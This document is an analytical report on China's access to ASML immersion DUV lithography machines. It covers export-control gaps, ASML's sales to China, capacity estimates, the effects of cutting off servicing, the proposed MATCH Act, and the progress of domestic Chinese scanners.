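Sources disagree about what SMIC can buy. The AI Futures Project says export controls have cut the company off from new ASML immersion machines. The House committee describes a narrower restriction on SMIC's advanced factories, which would leave the company free to apply to buy machines for its older ones. The AI Futures Project confirms that Chinese companies could still import the NXT:1980Di in 2026. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would end those sales.

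### Buyers that are not on a list

A restriction on named companies works only if other companies don't buy the machines for them. The House committee found that Chinese manufacturers nearly tripled their orders for the NXT:1980i between 2023 and 2024, purportedly for factories making older chips. Most of the 90 immersion machines that reached China in 2024 must therefore have been of this type.

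Some of the buyers were under the same control as a company already facing US restrictions. An investment company owned by the Shenzhen government controls the foundry PXW, which the United States restricted in December 2022. It also controls two other chip companies, SwaySure and Pengxinxu, which the United States restricted only in December 2024. For the two years in between, American suppliers needed a license to sell to PXW but not to SwaySure or Pengxinxu. Both were among the 30 largest Chinese customers of all five equipment makers between 2022 and 2024. The investment company also controls SiCarrier, which is trying to build machines to replace ASML's.

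The Pentagon has designated the DRAM maker CXMT a Chinese military company, but a sister company was on none of the lists. Four of the five equipment makers sold to CXMT, and all five sold to the sister company.

The clearest sign of substitution comes from Lam Research, an American maker of etching and deposition equipment. Between 2023 and 2024, its sales to Chinese companies then under restrictions fell by $900 million, while its sales to companies that only later came under restrictions rose by $2 billion. The committee says Lam "may have shifted" its sales from one group to the other.

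In 2025 the US Commerce Department published a rule to extend Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by one on the list. This would catch subsidiaries, but not companies that merely share an owner, as PXW and SwaySure do. It would also do little about Dutch machines. In 2024 ASML sold $2.98 billion worth of equipment to Chinese companies already on an American restricted list, about a quarter of its sales in China. The three American equipment makers together sold them $786 million worth.

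These figures are limited evidence of wrongdoing. The committee shows that related companies bought suitable machines in large numbers and could have shared them, but it doesn't trace any scanner from a permitted buyer to an advanced production line. It also doesn't accuse any equipment maker of breaking the law. It counts a company as restricted if it appears on any of three American lists, two of which govern investment and military designations, not equipment sales.

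The US government has also licensed many restricted sales. Between 2021 and 2024, one equipment maker applied for 196 licenses to supply SMIC and its affiliates. Officials approved 110 and denied 22, and the rest were pending or returned. The committee thinks the approvals were very likely for equipment to make older chips.

The committee and the American Enterprise Institute both want to replace this system with countrywide bans. The institute would define the banned machines by measurable properties such as overlay. *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from CNAS, another Washington think tank, argued that China's easy access to older lithography machines was a more serious threat than its reported EUV prototype. A countrywide ban would also hit factories making ordinary chips for cars and appliances, which is why the original controls spared equipment that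 can make both ordinary and advanced chips.

### ASML's sales and what the machines are for

China provided 8% of ASML's revenue at the start of 2023, according to Caixin Global's *ASML expects China revenue drop following backlog-fueled surge* (2026). By the third quarter, it accounted for 46% of the company's machine sales. Stockpiling was part of the reason, but some equipment makers told the House committee that they were also able to deliver Chinese orders from 2021 and 2022 because customers elsewhere had cut their spending in 2023.

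China's share has fallen since, but its spending has fallen much less. Zacks' *ASML's Revenue Mix is Changing* puts China at 41% of ASML's machine sales in 2024 and 33% in 2025. ASML's total machine sales rose from €21.8 billion to €24.5 billion over the same period, so sales to China fell from about €8.9 billion to €8.1 billion. ASML said its Chinese DUV business in 2025 was stronger than it had expected.

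For 2026, ASML expects China to provide about 20% of total sales, including servicing. In October 2025 heise online described the expected decline as a collapse. When ASML first gave the 20% figure, it forecast total sales of €34 billion to €39 billion (Quartr, *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 earnings summary*), which would have meant roughly €7 billion to €8 billion from China. By July 2026 it had raised its forecast to between €43 billion and €45 billion (ASML, 2026). In October it still expected about 20% to come from China, according to the Global Times article *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026). One fifth of the July forecast is about €8.8 billion, which would be only about 14% less than the €10.2 billion from China in 2024, even though China's share of sales would have almost halved.

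Supply is unlikely to force a sharper drop. ASML can build about 130 immersion machines in 2026 and plans to raise that by 30% in 2027, to about 170. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October that new Chinese factories should support demand in 2027 and beyond.

Most of these machines probably make older chips. According to Evertiq, ASML has said that most of its Chinese customers work on mature processes such as 28 nm. ASML has an interest in saying so, but the committee, which has the opposite interest, lent the claim some support when it found that China's capacity for advanced logic had grown little since 2020 while its share of the market for older chips was rising. Memory makers take many of the remaining machines. CXMT needs them to make DRAM, some of which could go into the HBM of Chinese AI accelerators.

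### How many wafers could the machines expose?

The American Enterprise Institute calculates the most that one immersion machine could do in a year:

275 wafers per hour × 8,760 hours = 2.4 million exposures

It estimates that the 90 machines bought in 2024 could support several million 7 nm wafers a year. Together they could make about 217 million exposures a year. At 82 exposures per wafer, the count used earlier for a 7 nm process without EUV, that would be enough for 2.6 million wafers, or about 220,000 a month.

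The calculation assumes that every machine exposes wafers at its rated speed every hour of the year, with no maintenance, test wafers, mask changes or waiting for other equipment, which no factory achieves. ASML's best demonstrated daily output for its latest immersion machines is about three quarters of what the 1980Fi's rated speed would allow. At that ratio, each machine would make 1.8 million exposures a year, and the 90 machines would produce about 2 million wafers. This is still an overestimate, because it assumes that every machine matches ASML's best day all year.

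A much larger reduction comes from how the machines are used. If nine of the 90 machines worked on 7 nm logic, those nine could expose about 200,000 wafers a year, or 17,000 a month. The actual proportion isn't public. Owners could move more machines to advanced chips, but they would also need suitable etching, deposition and measurement equipment. ASML told the House committee that immersion machines could reach 3 to 5 nm only with advanced etching and deposition equipment, and that yields would probably be too low to be economic.

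The number of finished chips also depends on how many working dies each wafer yields. A 300 mm wafer holds about 140 whole dies of 400 mm², the size of those in the Ascend 950. At yields of 25% to 50%, 35 to 70 of them work.

The institute is nevertheless right to conclude that China's fleet can almost certainly print the 1.6 million logic dies that Huawei wanted for 2026. At the yields above, this takes between 23,000 and 46,000 wafers, or 1.9 million to 3.7 million exposures at 82 per wafer. One or two machines working full time could make that many exposures. A real production line would spread the work over more machines, and a finer process would need more exposures, but the work would still need only a small fraction of the fleet. China's existing scanners could therefore expose far more AI chips than Huawei planned to make in 2026, provided that their owners assigned them to the task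 and had enough of the other equipment required.

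## What would happen if foreign sales and servicing stopped?

If ASML stopped selling immersion machines to China, Chinese factories could still use the roughly 350 they already have. If it also stopped servicing them, the machines would lose accuracy and eventually break down. Estimates of how long that would take range from one year to several. A bill before the US Congress, the MATCH Act, targets both sales and servicing.

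### What keeps a scanner running

ASML has roughly 10,000 people in customer support worldwide, almost a quarter of its staff. The American Enterprise Institute says that immersion machines need specialized maintenance about every six months, often from ASML's own engineers. *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, says that ASML stations engineers at the factories full time to calibrate machines, replace parts and prevent breakdowns. The six-month figure probably refers to the larger scheduled jobs.

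Calibration matters most for advanced chips. The moving stage, the sensors and the lens all drift slightly with heat and wear, and uncorrected drift worsens overlay. Cuts in 10 nm lines can be off by only 5 nm. If the overlay error of each exposure grew from 2.5 nm to 4 nm, the combined error of two exposures would rise from about 3.5 nm to 5.7 nm and ruin many of the cuts. The same machine could still make 28 nm chips, so a neglected scanner would become useless for 7 nm production well before it stopped working.

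The light source is an excimer laser, which makes 193 nm light by passing an electric discharge through a gas containing argon and fluorine. The gas degrades, and when the laser wears out, an ASML engineer has to replace it. The lasers come from Cymer, a Californian company that ASML owns, or from Gigaphoton of Japan. Ultraviolet light also slowly damages the lens, which the German company Zeiss makes. Software controls all of these parts and compensates for many of their errors.

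### What Chinese companies could take over

Labor would be the easiest to replace. ASML hires field engineers in China directly, and equipment makers commonly use local subcontractors. ChinaTalk expects that if ASML withdrew, these engineers would stay and do the same work for the factories at higher pay. But ASML may still send specialists from the Netherlands for some of the harder jobs.

Parts would be harder to get. The Chinese company Beijing RSLaser might be able to supply light sources. ChinaTalk also describes a large trade in unauthorized parts, which vendors make from leaked designs. Factories could strip some scanners to repair others. It is less clear whether the Japanese company Gigaphoton could keep delivering lasers, because that would depend on Japan's rules and on how strictly the United States enforced its own.

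| Task | Who does it now | Who could do it without ASML |
|---|---|---|
| Routine maintenance and calibration | ASML's engineers, mostly local | The same engineers, under new employers |
| Light source | Cymer or Gigaphoton makes it, ASML installs it | RSLaser, or Gigaphoton if governments allowed it |
| Smaller parts | ASML and its suppliers | Unauthorized vendors, or scrapped machines |
| Lens replacement | ASML and Zeiss | No obvious substitute except scrapped machines |
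| Software | ASML | Local engineers, working from the installed version |

Local engineers have some experience with the software. The American Enterprise Institute says Chinese engineers have reportedly kept building their own multi-patterning software despite American restrictions. But writing software for a working scanner is easier than diagnosing a broken one without the manufacturer's help.

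### How quickly output would fall

ChinaTalk reports that some unnamed experts think all the machines would be inoperable within a year, but it doubts that factories would come to a halt. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the MATCH Act, says ending sales and servicing could make Huawei's existing fleet obsolete within a few years. Neither source gives failure rates.

The closest precedent is the US rules that have prevented Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from servicing their machines in advanced Chinese factories since October 2022. SMIC still introduced its N+2 process in 2023 and N+3 in 2025, so the loss of American engineers didn't stop production or prevent improvement.

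Losing foreign support for scanners would probably be harder for Chinese factories to cope with. The American companies mostly make machines for etching, deposition and measurement. ChinaTalk considers Chinese etching and deposition tools to be at or near the level that advanced chips require, so a factory can often replace a broken American machine with a Chinese one, but it has no comparable replacement for a scanner. ASML and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment maker, also kept helping SMIC throughout this period.

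The number of machines China could keep running would depend heavily on the failure rate. Shilov (2026), in *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*, reports an estimate that 270 of China's immersion machines are ASML scanners capable of 7 nm production. If, for illustration, a fifth of the working scanners failed permanently each year, 138 would be left after three years, compared with 34 if half failed each year.

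Even 34 scanners might be enough for AI chips, given how few Huawei's 2026 target requires. The government could reserve the best machines still working for AI chips. Makers of memory and ordinary chips would then lose capacity first.

The calculation could be too optimistic for China, because it assumes that machines fail at a steady rate. If they all depend on a part that nobody in China can make, and that part lasts about five years, machines of the same age would fail at around the same time, including the unusually large number that China bought in 2024. Yields would also start to drop before the machines failed, as overlay drifted.

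### The MATCH Act

Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act in the House of Representatives on April 2, 2026. Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, lead the Senate version. As introduced, the House bill would ban sales of DUV lithography machines to all of China, according to Tom's Hardware, and restrict five Chinese chip companies by name. ChinaTalk's list of targets includes SMIC, CXMT and the flash memory maker YMTC, along with any other Chinese factory that makes advanced chips. The bill would also cover spare parts and software support for machines already in China, The Economist reported.

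Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. After that the United States would apply its foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to goods made abroad with American technology. The rule could cover ASML's machines partly because they use light sources that Cymer makes in California. The United States could fine a company that broke the rule, seize its assets or cut off its access to American technology.

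Sources disagree about how the two original versions treated servicing. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026) attributes the servicing cutoff to the Senate version. ChinaTalk found the two versions identical in substance, with the Senate's putting more emphasis on incentives for allies.

The disagreement matters less under the latest draft legislation. On December 8, the House and Senate released drafts of the annual defense bill with identical language on export controls (Stan, 2026, *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act*). Companies would need a license to service equipment at Chinese chip factories. Foreign-owned factories in China would be exempt, and the rules would expire after five years.

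Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, called this text softer than the original. He said it would still ban the use of US technology in several important tools that companies can currently export to China (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The effect on servicing would depend on how many licenses the Commerce Department granted. It has approved many for SMIC's suppliers. ChinaTalk expected the Trump administration to do no more than the act required.

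Congress passes a defense bill nearly every year, so lawmakers often attach other measures to it. By mid-July the MATCH Act was part of a package of amendments to the Senate's version, but Democrats blocked debate because they opposed the Iran war and the bill's cost, according to a news report posted by Senator Banks's office (2026). The chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed the chip measures in early December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, then said the act was too broad and could slip to 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The drafts released on December 8 still included the act. As of December 9, the House could vote on the bill within days.

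If the act became law on December 31, 2026, the 150 days would end on May 30, 2027. Chinese companies would probably try to stockpile machines before then, as they did before the Dutch restrictions of January 2024. ASML plans to build about 170 immersion machines in 2027, or about 70 in 150 days, and it also has customers outside China. Stockpiling could therefore add a few dozen machines to the Chinese fleet, but not hundreds.

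### The Dutch, European, Japanese and Chinese positions

The Dutch government objects mainly to another country deciding what Dutch companies may export. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might no longer be able to do any business in China (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). He went to Washington on December 9 to lobby against the US bill. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely ill-advised" and unnecessary given existing agreements (ABC News, *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban*, 2026). The European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, also says allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation.

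ASML could also lose sales, though perhaps less than the headlines suggest. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) put the sales at risk at up to $9 billion, nearly everything ASML expects to sell in China this year. The investment research firm Morningstar estimated €5 billion to €7 billion and said ASML could redirect most of the machines to other customers because demand is so strong.

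Japan, like the Netherlands, still allows its companies to service equipment in advanced Chinese factories. The act would give Japan the same 150 days to change that policy. Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon could lose business.

ChinaTalk cites an earlier attempt to impose American rules on European companies. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to continue, and the administration withdrew the order within months. In ChinaTalk's view, the allies are less likely to resist this time because they have negotiated over chip controls for years and have already accepted some use of the foreign direct product rule. Losing sales to China also threatens particular companies, whereas European leaders saw the pipeline as a national interest.

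China's government has denounced the American measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). ASML told Dutch members of parliament that the curbs could provoke Chinese retaliation, and the American Enterprise Institute, which supports tighter controls, considers retaliation likely. It could include restrictions on rare earths.

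### Would a ban slow down Chinese machines or speed them up?

The American Enterprise Institute argues for ending servicing mainly because China's existing scanners could otherwise run indefinitely, which would undermine every restriction on new sales. The institute is right that a sales ban alone would do little to AI chip production in the short term, since China already has far more scanners than Huawei's current plans require. Supporters in Congress also consider the current rules unfair to American equipment makers, who have lost service work that their Dutch and Japanese competitors kept.

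ASML argues that a ban would speed up Chinese development. @lithos_graphein, a pseudonymous engineer who reports 30 years of experience in lithography, makes the most detailed case for this view. The engineer argues that a withdrawal would let the Shanghai toolmaker Aishengna service and take apart 350 scanners worth more than $25 billion, and give it the data they generate, which even their owners can't see today. The engineer also thinks China is nowhere near replacing ASML and sees no need to rush a ban, because the chips that China can make with its present machines will become obsolete.

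Chinese companies can already dismantle a scanner. Asia Times relayed a claim by Brandon Weichert, an American commentator, that one of them took apart an ASML machine, couldn't put it back together and called ASML for help. Nobody has confirmed the story. If it is true, it shows that reverse engineering is difficult and that ASML's presence in China doesn't prevent it.

A withdrawal would still make reverse engineering cheaper and less risky. By @lithos_graphein's figures, the average machine is worth about $70 million, and an owner who dismantles one today also risks losing ASML's help with the rest of its fleet. If ASML had already withdrawn, owners would no longer face that risk, and they could study scanners that had broken down. Former ASML engineers could explain what they had learned from years of repairs. But engineers who took a lens apart would learn its shape, not how to make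 glass that pure or polish it that accurately.

The machine data could be more valuable than the parts. A scanner's logs can show which components drift, how quickly, and how the software compensates. A new manufacturer with a handful of machines would need years to learn what ASML learns from its large fleet. However, a ban wouldn't automatically unlock the data. If owners can't read it now, Aishengna would have to get past whatever protects it, and ASML would presumably keep the older records. @lithos_graphein calls the loss an "irreversible catastrophe", which seems too strong because the loss depends on these further steps.

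The engineer also argues that continued sales keep domestic competitors out. Nikon makes immersion scanners that @lithos_graphein considers as good as ASML's, yet it can't get them into advanced factories. A factory tunes its whole process to the scanners it has, and switching to a different model can take months of testing and spoil many wafers. As long as ASML's machines are available, factories have little commercial reason to take that risk on an unproven Chinese one.

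Chinese factories seem to be taking domestic immersion machines anyway. *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* (James, 2026) relays a report of roughly five such machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT as the first customers. All three fear losing ASML as a supplier, which gives them a reason to buy that Nikon's potential customers lack. The threat of a ban therefore already creates some of the demand that @lithos_graphein expects from the ban itself.

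Continued foreign supply probably weakens demand for domestic machines but doesn't eliminate it. A factory that can buy from ASML can still try a Chinese scanner on undemanding layers. Without ASML, it would have to use Chinese scanners for more critical work, and their makers would find and fix faults sooner. More demand doesn't guarantee a working machine, though. Chinese factories have been unable to buy foreign EUV machines since 2019, leaving that market entirely to domestic companies, but none of them has a commercial product yet.

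A ban could thus speed up the development of Chinese scanners but still leave China with fewer scanners for several years. If the reported delivery plan holds, domestic manufacturers will have supplied about 25 immersion machines by the end of 2027. China has recently been adding between 40 and 80 ASML machines a year. Even if domestic machines performed as well as ASML's, 20 a year would replace at most half of the lost purchases, with none left to replace scanners that broke down.

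## How good are China's own immersion DUV machines?

China's own immersion scanners can probably print 28 nm chips, but nobody has shown publicly that they do so accurately, quickly and reliably enough for a factory. The state-owned company Aishengna reportedly began building them in 2026, with about five planned for that year and 20 for 2027. The company has published no performance figures. By outside estimates, the machine is similar to those ASML sold between 2007 and 2010.

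### From SMEE to Yuliangsheng

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) opened in 2002 to build Chinese DUV machines. The government asked it for a dry scanner with a 193 nm argon fluoride laser, according to the AI Futures Project. SMEE fell well short, and the state started a second program in 2008. The resulting machine, the SSA600, can print 90 nm chips but found almost no buyers. SMEE had a prototype in 2011, but a 90 nm machine passed its official acceptance test only in 2018, according to *国产光刻机突传年产5台，张江高科终于等到了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网.

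SMEE had a little more success with simpler machines. A krypton fluoride scanner, which uses 248 nm light, brought in about $50 million in the early 2010s before SMEE dropped it for lack of demand. SMEE's machines for chip packaging, which print much coarser patterns, sold better. In 2025 SMEE moved them into a separate company, AMIES, and returned its focus to scanners for making the chips themselves.

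SMEE intends its immersion machine, the SSA800, for 28 nm chips, but there is little evidence that a working one exists. In December 2023 a shareholder wrote online that SMEE had developed a 28 nm machine, then deleted the post. Two years later the science ministry announced a contract for an SMEE scanner called the SSC800/10, and the "800" in the name led to rumors that it was the immersion model. The scanner is actually a krypton fluoride machine for 110 nm chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*.

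A Korean financial journalist, 배 (2026), in *[중국판 ASML 프로젝트] ②'아이성나'로 이어지는 DUV 생태계 해부*, reports that SMEE publicly showed the SSA800 at a Shanghai trade fair in March 2026, but the AI Futures Project wrote three months later that the machine seemed to exist mostly in statements and rumors.

In November 2026 SMEE exhibited models of its two newest scanners in Shanghai, the krypton fluoride SSC800 and the lower-resolution SSB800, both of them dry. 21世纪经济报道's *重大突破！我国新一代光刻机模型亮相* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, relays SMEE's claims that more than 90% of the key components are Chinese, that the machines have processed over ten million wafers on customers' production lines, and that they are available to run more than 92% of the time. SMEE gave no overlay or throughput figures, saying only that both scanners were closely catching up with the international benchmark.

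If true, these claims would be a real but modest advance on SMEE's earlier record. A scanner averaging 4,000 wafers a day would process ten million in just under seven years, so seven such machines could have processed that many in one year. If SMEE measures uptime the way ASML does, its machines are down 8% of the time, compared with less than 3% for ASML's NXT:1980Di. DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) repeats the 90% figure, which means little without a definition of "key components". SMEE lists the lens, the stages and the alignment sensors among the parts under Chinese control, but not the laser.

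Shanghai Yuliangsheng, a newer rival, seems to have overtaken SMEE in immersion lithography. Yuliangsheng was founded around 2022 and belongs to the toolmaker SiCarrier, which came out of Huawei. According to Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?*, Huawei, SiCarrier and Yuliangsheng jointly developed China's first immersion machine, with technical help and staff from SMEE and several research institutes. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing a Yuliangsheng machine for 28 nm chips.

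### The reports of July 2026

In *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* (July 27, 2026), the American technology news outlet The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion machines, citing two people familiar with the situation. The company, which the article did not name, planned to build about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, and to deliver the first to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT within the year.

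Chinese investors assumed it was SMEE. Shares in Zhangjiang Hi-Tech, a business-park developer that owns almost 11% of SMEE, rose by the exchange's daily limit. ASML's shares fell by more than 8%, a loss of roughly $44 billion in market value, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*.

On July 28 the Reuters journalist Potkin reported, citing a single anonymous source, that the manufacturer was Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. The source said that Aishengna had absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE, and that the machine needed further testing and was far from matching ASML's.

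Public records support parts of this account. Aishengna was founded in August 2023 and has registered capital of 7 billion yuan, about $1 billion. Its only shareholders are two state-owned companies, Shanghai Electric Holding and a subsidiary of Shanghai International Trust. It shares an address with Yuliangsheng. Aishengna has no website and has disclosed nothing about its operations, and neither it nor its reported customers answered Reuters' questions. 배 describes Aishengna as a control center that links state money, research institutes, toolmakers and chip factories, but notes that nobody has officially confirmed a direct role for Huawei or SiCarrier.

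If the merger of teams is real, it eases a problem with China's earlier approach of having rival projects. Rival projects protect a country against any one of them failing, but they also divide a small pool of engineers and customers. Lithography engineers learn mainly from machines running in factories, and three or four competing makers would each have had only one or two such machines to learn from.

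### What has reached the factories

Sources disagree about whether the first five machines have arrived. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) stated on July 30 that Aishengna had already delivered them. Two days earlier, Reuters had reported that the deliveries were expected later in the year. On November 5, 中财网's *国产DUV光刻机量产突破 28nm设备加速替代* (2026), a Chinese financial news item, still listed the five deliveries as a forecast, though it may have repeated the July reports. The trade publication All About Industries cites Chinese media reports of six machines by the end of 2026 and attributes the machines to Yuliangsheng.

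SMIC has probably had at least one domestic immersion machine since 2025, because the Financial Times and Reuters' source both described tests that began that year. The machines now in production are probably a version of the same design. No yield, overlay or throughput results from these tests have become public.

ANI's *China's DUV Tool Jolts Chip Industry, Yield Test Looms* (2026) repeats guesses by some Korean experts, first published in The Korea Herald, that testing could take two to three years and that initial yields might be 10–20%. The experts say profitable mass production requires 90%. The testing period is plausible, but the yields are harder to interpret because yield depends on the chip and the whole process as well as the scanner. The 90% threshold also can't apply to every product, since SMIC sells AI chips with yields that are probably well below that.

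### Comparison with ASML's machines

| | On the market | Numerical aperture | Overlay | Wafers per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML NXT:1950i | 2009 | 1.35 | about 3 nm | no more than 250 |
| ASML NXT:1980Di | 2015 | 1.35 | 2.5 nm between machines | 275 |
| ASML NXT:1980Fi | current | 1.35 | 2.5 nm between machines | 330 |
| Aishengna's machine | first deliveries planned for 2026 | unpublished | unpublished | unpublished |
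| SMEE SSA800 | no known sales | unpublished | unpublished | unpublished |

The overlay for the NXT:1950i is Raaijmakers's figure for ASML's best immersion machine in 2010, so it may come from a different test than the other two figures. The limit on the NXT:1950i's speed follows from the 250 wafers an hour ASML had reached just before the NXT:1980Di. ASML's most accurate immersion machines, which China can't buy, now have an overlay of about 1 nm.

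Outsiders differ slightly on which ASML systems the Chinese machine resembles. The AI Futures Project compares Yuliangsheng's prototype to ASML's systems of 2007 and expects a 2027 production model to be similar to the NXT:1950i. The Chinese media reports cited by All About Industries also compare the Chinese machine to the NXT:1950i. 钟 (2026), in *中国国产DUV光刻机实现量产突破*, puts it at ASML's level of around 2010. None of these comparisons includes a measurement. They may all be based on the 28 nm label, in which case their agreement is only weak additional evidence.

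The 28 nm label is a weak guide to what the machine can do. The finest wires in a 28 nm chip have a pitch of around 90 nm, or a half-pitch of 45 nm. By the Rayleigh formula, a lens with a numerical aperture of 1.2 would print a half-pitch of 43 nm at the k1 of 0.27 that ASML achieves. Aishengna could therefore meet the 28 nm target with a weaker lens than ASML's.

Such a machine would also have enough resolution for 7 nm chips, because multi-patterning starts from lines that any immersion scanner can print. The difficulty is overlay. If the machine matched the NXT:1950i's 3 nm overlay, two independent exposures would be misaligned by about 4.2 nm, which is most of the 5 nm allowance for cutting 10 nm lines. At 28 nm, where the lines are about 45 nm wide, the corresponding allowance is more than 20 nm. So a machine could perform well in 28 nm tests but still ruin most 7 nm chips if the factory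 used it for their critical layers.

### Inside the machine

A scanner's accuracy depends on all of its main parts. If six of them each contribute an independent error of 1 nm, the combined error is about 2.4 nm. If one of the six contributes 3 nm instead, the total rises to about 3.7 nm. A Chinese manufacturer therefore needs competent suppliers for every part, because one excellent part can't make up for a poor one.

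배 and Tom's Hardware name the likely suppliers, though Aishengna has confirmed none of them:

| Part | Likely Chinese developer | Leading foreign supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Laser | Beijing RSLaser | Cymer, Gigaphoton |
| Projection lens | Research institutes in Changchun and Shanghai | Zeiss |
| Twin wafer stage | UPrecision, founded by a Tsinghua University team | ASML |
| Water system | None named | ASML |
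| Alignment sensors | None named; SMEE has its own for dry machines | ASML |
| Control software | None named | ASML |

**Laser.** The laser has to produce light within a band less than a thousandth of a nanometer wide, because the lens focuses different wavelengths at different distances. It also has to fire fast, because its pulses vary slightly in energy and each point on the wafer needs enough of them for the variations to largely average out. If the wafer moves at 500 mm a second under a slit of light 5 mm wide, each point is lit for a hundredth of a second. A laser firing 4,000 times a second delivers 40 pulses in that time. If single pulses vary by 5%, the total dose varies by only 0.8%.

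RSLaser has a prototype that fires at this rate of 4 kHz, or 4,000 times a second. Tom's Hardware reports that the company built it for 90 nm and 65 nm machines and considers it generations behind what 28 nm immersion requires. Lasers in modern immersion scanners fire about 6,000 times a second, so a scanner using RSLaser's prototype would have to move the wafer a third more slowly to give each point the same number of pulses. Aishengna may use a newer Chinese laser that nobody has described in public, or an imported one. Cymer, Gigaphoton and Coherent hold more than 80% of the market for these lasers.

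The **projection lens** must have a high numerical aperture and place every point of the image within about a nanometer of its intended position. Small distortions matter less when two layers are printed through the same lens, because both patterns shift in the same way. With different lenses, the shifts don't cancel, and overlay (the alignment between layers) gets worse. The distortions of Chinese lenses therefore have to be similar from one lens to the next, and ideally similar to those of Zeiss's lenses.

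The institutes in the table do basic research on DUV and EUV optics, which is different from producing 20 nearly identical lenses a year. Zeiss has been ASML's sole supplier of projection optics since 1983. Zeiss's semiconductor division had revenue of €4.1 billion in 2024, about four times Aishengna's registered capital. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese substitutes for optics and lasers are thought to be lacking.

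**Twin wafer stage.** A modern scanner has two stages so it can measure one wafer while it exposes another. At 330 wafers an hour, the machine has 11 seconds per wafer to expose the equivalent of 80 full-size fields, or 0.14 seconds per field. The stage must therefore average at least 240 mm a second along the 33 mm field, and the mask nearly a meter a second in the opposite direction. Any position error during exposure adds directly to overlay error. The stage in ASML's newest EUV machine checks and corrects its position 20,000 times a second, according to Nikkei Asia. SMEE says its new dry scanners have fast twin stages of its own design, so Chinese engineers have working experience with twin stages. UPrecision develops wafer stages, but 배 found no official statement on whether it takes part in Aishengna's project.

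An immersion machine has to keep a thin layer of water under the lens while the wafer moves quickly beneath it. A bubble distorts the image, and a droplet left behind can leave a defect when it dries. Evaporation also cools the wafer. Silicon shrinks by about 2.6 parts per million for each degree Celsius, so cooling of a hundredth of a degree would shrink an unconstrained 300 mm wafer by about 8 nm from edge to edge. The scanner can correct for uniform shrinkage, but shrinkage around a cold patch is harder to correct. SMEE's record with dry machines is not evidence that it can solve these problems, because those machines have no water under the lens.

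Before each exposure, sensors find the alignment marks that earlier steps left on the wafer and map the height of its surface. Immersion optics with a numerical aperture of 1.35 keep the image sharp only over a depth of about 100 nm, so the machine must continually adjust the wafer's height and tilt. Films on top of the marks can hide them at some wavelengths, and Canon's newest krypton fluoride scanner lets the factory choose the alignment wavelength to suit its materials. Because a sensor's performance depends on the customer's process, a Chinese maker can develop good sensors only with access to real production wafers.

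**Control software** corrects errors from the machine's other parts, and to write it, engineers need data on how the hardware behaves over months of use. The AI Futures Project expects AI coding agents to help Chinese toolmakers with software, but the agents can't supply this data if nobody has collected it.

It is unclear how much of Aishengna's machine is imported. 钟 writes that some key components still come from Japan and appears to credit Tom's Hardware, but a later Tom's Hardware article says it isn't known what Japanese equipment, if any, the machines contain. SMEE's 90% figure covers only dry machines, so it doesn't settle the question. If Aishengna depends on foreign lasers or lens materials, export controls on a few components could stop its production more easily than they could stop the 350 ASML machines already in China.

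### How a factory qualifies a scanner

Qualification is the testing a factory requires before it uses a machine on wafers it intends to sell. Engineers first expose test wafers and measure line widths, overlay and defects. They then split batches of product wafers between the new machine and an established one, keeping every other step the same. If chips from both groups perform equally well, the factory approves the new machine for the layer tested and moves on to another layer.

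Engineers can measure line widths and overlay within hours, but measuring yield takes much longer. At 1 to 1.5 days per mask layer, a 28 nm chip with 40 layers spends six to nine weeks in production. A problem that shows up only in the finished chip takes about two months to discover, and checking whether a fix has worked takes about two more. Two to three years of testing would allow roughly 12 to 27 production runs, one after another. Factories can run several experiments at once, but having five machines spread across three companies limits how many.

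Reliability is slow to measure because it depends on rare failures. Five Chinese-made machines running without a break accumulate 3,600 operating hours in a 30-day month. The 350 immersion machines already in China accumulate 70 times as many, so the five would need almost six years to match one month of that fleet's operation.

A new scanner also has to work with the ones a factory already has. *佳能新光刻机，挑战ASML？* (王, 2026) describes how this affects Canon, which has made scanners for decades. Canon gives its new krypton fluoride machine an overlay of 4 nm, close to the industry's best, but doesn't state whether that applies to one machine or to several used together. Even if Canon's machines match one another that well, they may match ASML's less well, because lenses and stages from different makers distort the pattern differently. A factory full of ASML machines has to pay to test the combination,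 and it can avoid that cost by buying from ASML again.

Aishengna faces the same obstacle with a less proven product. With five of its machines beside hundreds from ASML, nearly every wafer that passes through one of them will also pass through an ASML scanner. The factory can limit the damage by using the Chinese machines for layers that tolerate larger errors, and will probably start there. The factory will also need a matching coating and developing machine and a suitable resist, and Chinese suppliers are weak in both.

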